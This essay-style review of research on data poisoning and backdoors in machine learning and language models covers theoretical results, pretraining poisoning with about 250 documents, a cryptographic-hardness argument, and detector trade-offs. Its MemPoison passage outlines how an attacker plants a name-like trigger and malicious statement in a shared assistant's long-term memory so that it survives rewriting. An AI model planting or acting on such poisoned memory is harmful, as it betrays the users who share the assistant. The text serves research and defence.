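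To prove that training produces a backdoor, theorists need a description of training simple enough to analyse, and they have only recently had one for attention. Wang and Arora took the learnable token in their model from Tarzanagh and colleagues' 2023 paper on token selection, and presented their theorem at a conference in July 2025. Sakamoto and Sato presented their analysis of attention trained on false labels at the same conference. Theorists therefore applied the new description to poisoning within about two years.

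The order in which other theorems appeared mostly fits this explanation. Levine and Feizi's worst-case proof and Manoj and Blum's result for an idealised learner came first, and neither required an analysis of training. Theorems about backdoors planted by gradient descent followed in 2024 and 2025. Wang and colleagues' statistical bounds are an exception because they date from 2024, even though they apply to any learner whose error shrinks with more data.

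A lack of tools can't explain the gap for linear models, though. Flynn and colleagues build their main theorem on a general result about normally distributed clusters by Loureiro and others, which Seddik and Seddik date to 2021. Five years passed before anyone used it to produce the exact curves for trigger strength. Seddik and Seddik's calculation requires even less mathematics. Once they reduce the problem to three coordinates, the trained neuron is the solution of five linear equations whose coefficients are averages over normal distributions, and mathematicians could have solved those equations long before 2017.

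In some cases, experiments got ahead partly because they supplied the facts that theorists later tried to explain. Before that, theorists probably lacked a reason to ask about them. Seddik and Seddik cite Souly and colleagues' finding about poison counts as the motivation for their own work. Flynn and colleagues open with three effects in ResNet-18 and then prove versions of them for simpler classifiers. One of those effects, that attacks succeed less often when the training trigger is too strong, is hard to guess in advance.

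### Targets that keep moving

The attacks have also become harder to define. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties in research on attacks against language models, including defining success, limiting what the attacker can do and reproducing results. Of the six research areas they compare, only poisoning has all seven.

When an attacker ties a trigger to a label in an image classifier, researchers can measure success by counting how often the trigger produces that label. Getting a chatbot to produce harmful content is a goal with no formal definition, and developers train against it. Training also now has several stages, and a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a test of generated text has to compare whole distributions of possible responses. Researchers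 often use another language model to score responses, but the paper reports that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

Attackers have even changed where they put the poison. In *MemPoison* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues attack assistants that keep a long-term memory of their conversations. Without touching the training data, the attacker mentions a trigger and a malicious statement in a chat with an assistant that several people share, and the assistant stores both. When a later request contains the trigger, the assistant retrieves the statement and acts on it.

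The main difficulty is getting the malicious text through the step before storage, when the assistant's software discards unimportant text and rewrites the rest. The attack therefore joins the trigger and the malicious statement into one coherent sentence, and optimises the trigger to look like a name, because rewriting tends to preserve names. It succeeded up to 95% of the time. Theorems about how poisoned examples change a model's weights don't apply here, because the attack leaves the weights unchanged.

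However, vague goals are less of an obstacle for backdoors than for many other attacks, because researchers can choose an output that is easy to recognise, as Souly and colleagues did with gibberish. Theorists can do the same. Ghitu and Wicker precisely defined two kinds of protection for generated text and proved guarantees for both. They found little earlier work on the problem, and their guarantees came six years after Levine and Feizi proved theirs for classification labels.

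Experimenters have also been slow to move beyond classification. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) tests an attention-manipulating attack on two classification tasks, sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. The dissertation's attacks on text generation target models that describe images or answer questions about them.

Rando and colleagues discuss the view that theorems about chatbots are scarce partly because of what researchers chose to study, and not only because the targets keep changing. The field could have defined simplified problems for language models, as it did for images when it allowed attackers only small changes to each pixel, but it mostly preferred to study realistic attackers with no such limits.

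Publication and funding may also favour attacks, but this is conjecture. A surprising attack is easier to explain to a reviewer or a government than a theorem about one neuron. Rando and colleagues criticise the field's direction at length but give no figures on acceptance rates or grants. Team size is weak evidence of a bias, because pretraining 72 models, as Souly and colleagues did, would take more people and money than a proof under any system of funding. Their paper has thirteen authors from five institutions, including a government institute and an AI company, while Wang and Arora are two researchers at one university.

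### Where theory came first

Theory has sometimes been ahead of experiment. Four years before Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, Manoj and Blum pointed out that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their fraction, although their theorem could not have predicted a number as low as 250.

Manoj and Blum's remark doesn't seem to have prompted the experiments. Souly and colleagues don't cite their paper, and were responding to earlier pretraining attacks that assumed control of a fixed percentage of the data. Their claim to have shown "for the first time" that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant is compatible with the older theorem, because it concerns measurements on language models. Still, experimenters had to rediscover the distinction between the number and the percentage of poisoned examples, which theorists had already drawn.

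The order of theory and experiment is less simple for attacks with one poisoned example. Wang and colleagues asked in 2024 when an attack could succeed as the poisoned fraction of the training data approaches zero, and Peinemann and colleagues later proved an answer for linear models. Before that proof, three groups had shown that one poisoned document could backdoor a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query, with success rates from 28% to 100%. Their experiments did not show which other tasks were vulnerable or how well the model would still do its ordinary work.

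*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is the clearest example of an experiment that tests an existing theorem. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. Blocking triggers one at a time is useless because the attacker can always generate another, so the defender has to recover the rule. Cryptographers have designed rules that are easy to apply with a secret key but that nobody without the key can feasibly learn from examples. If an attacker could install such a rule by poisoning, no defender could feasibly reconstruct it.

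Kaneko proves that this is impossible when the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a sample S of inputs labelled by V. For any new input x, let h_S(x) be 1 if the trained model's backdoor activates on x, and 0 if it doesn't. Then h_S is a prediction of V, and the attacker obtained it from labelled examples, so the attack is itself a method for learning the rule. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and activates wrongly on a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

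$$\Pr\left[h_S(x) \ne V(x)\right] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

A backdoor that works also predicts which inputs satisfy its trigger rule. If it misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, its error is at most 5%. So if no efficient method can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. If an attack installs a rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get an equally good copy.

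Kaneko then tested the theorem on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoored models were supposed to answer every trigger with a fixed string, so success was easy to check. Attack success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the secret key was a single position in the input. When the key was fully random, recovering the rule became an instance of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. Backdoors from earlier papers, based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, showed the same link between installing a rule and reconstructing it.

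The theorem covers large language models because its proof doesn't depend on the details of the training procedure. For the same reason, it can't predict how many poisoned examples a particular rule needs. It assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, and obtaining that set may be the hardest part in practice. It also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs using the secret, or who write the rule directly into the weights.

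Theory can also point experimenters to attacks they might otherwise miss. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses kernel regression as an exact model of very wide networks. With strong enough poison, the input direction along which the model's loss has the greatest curvature aligns with the trigger, so a defender can use it to search for the trigger. But for non-linear kernels, the paper identifies a range in which the backdoor still works without this detectable alignment. Linear models have no such range, so a defender who tested a detector only on them could overestimate its reliability. The paper also proves that penalising the model's sensitivity to small input changes weakens the backdoor but makes the model fit the data less well.

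### Questions that don't need a theorem

The missing theory matters little for some decisions. Rando and colleagues argue that demonstrating an attack is valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. Fewer than a hundred poisoned examples changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, and a company deciding whether to fine-tune on text from strangers can use that result without knowing why it happened.

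For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller, formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Kaneko's question about secret rules is a good example, because experiments alone could not have answered it. If a hundred defenders had failed to reconstruct a trigger rule, the rule might have been impossible to learn, or their methods might have been poor.
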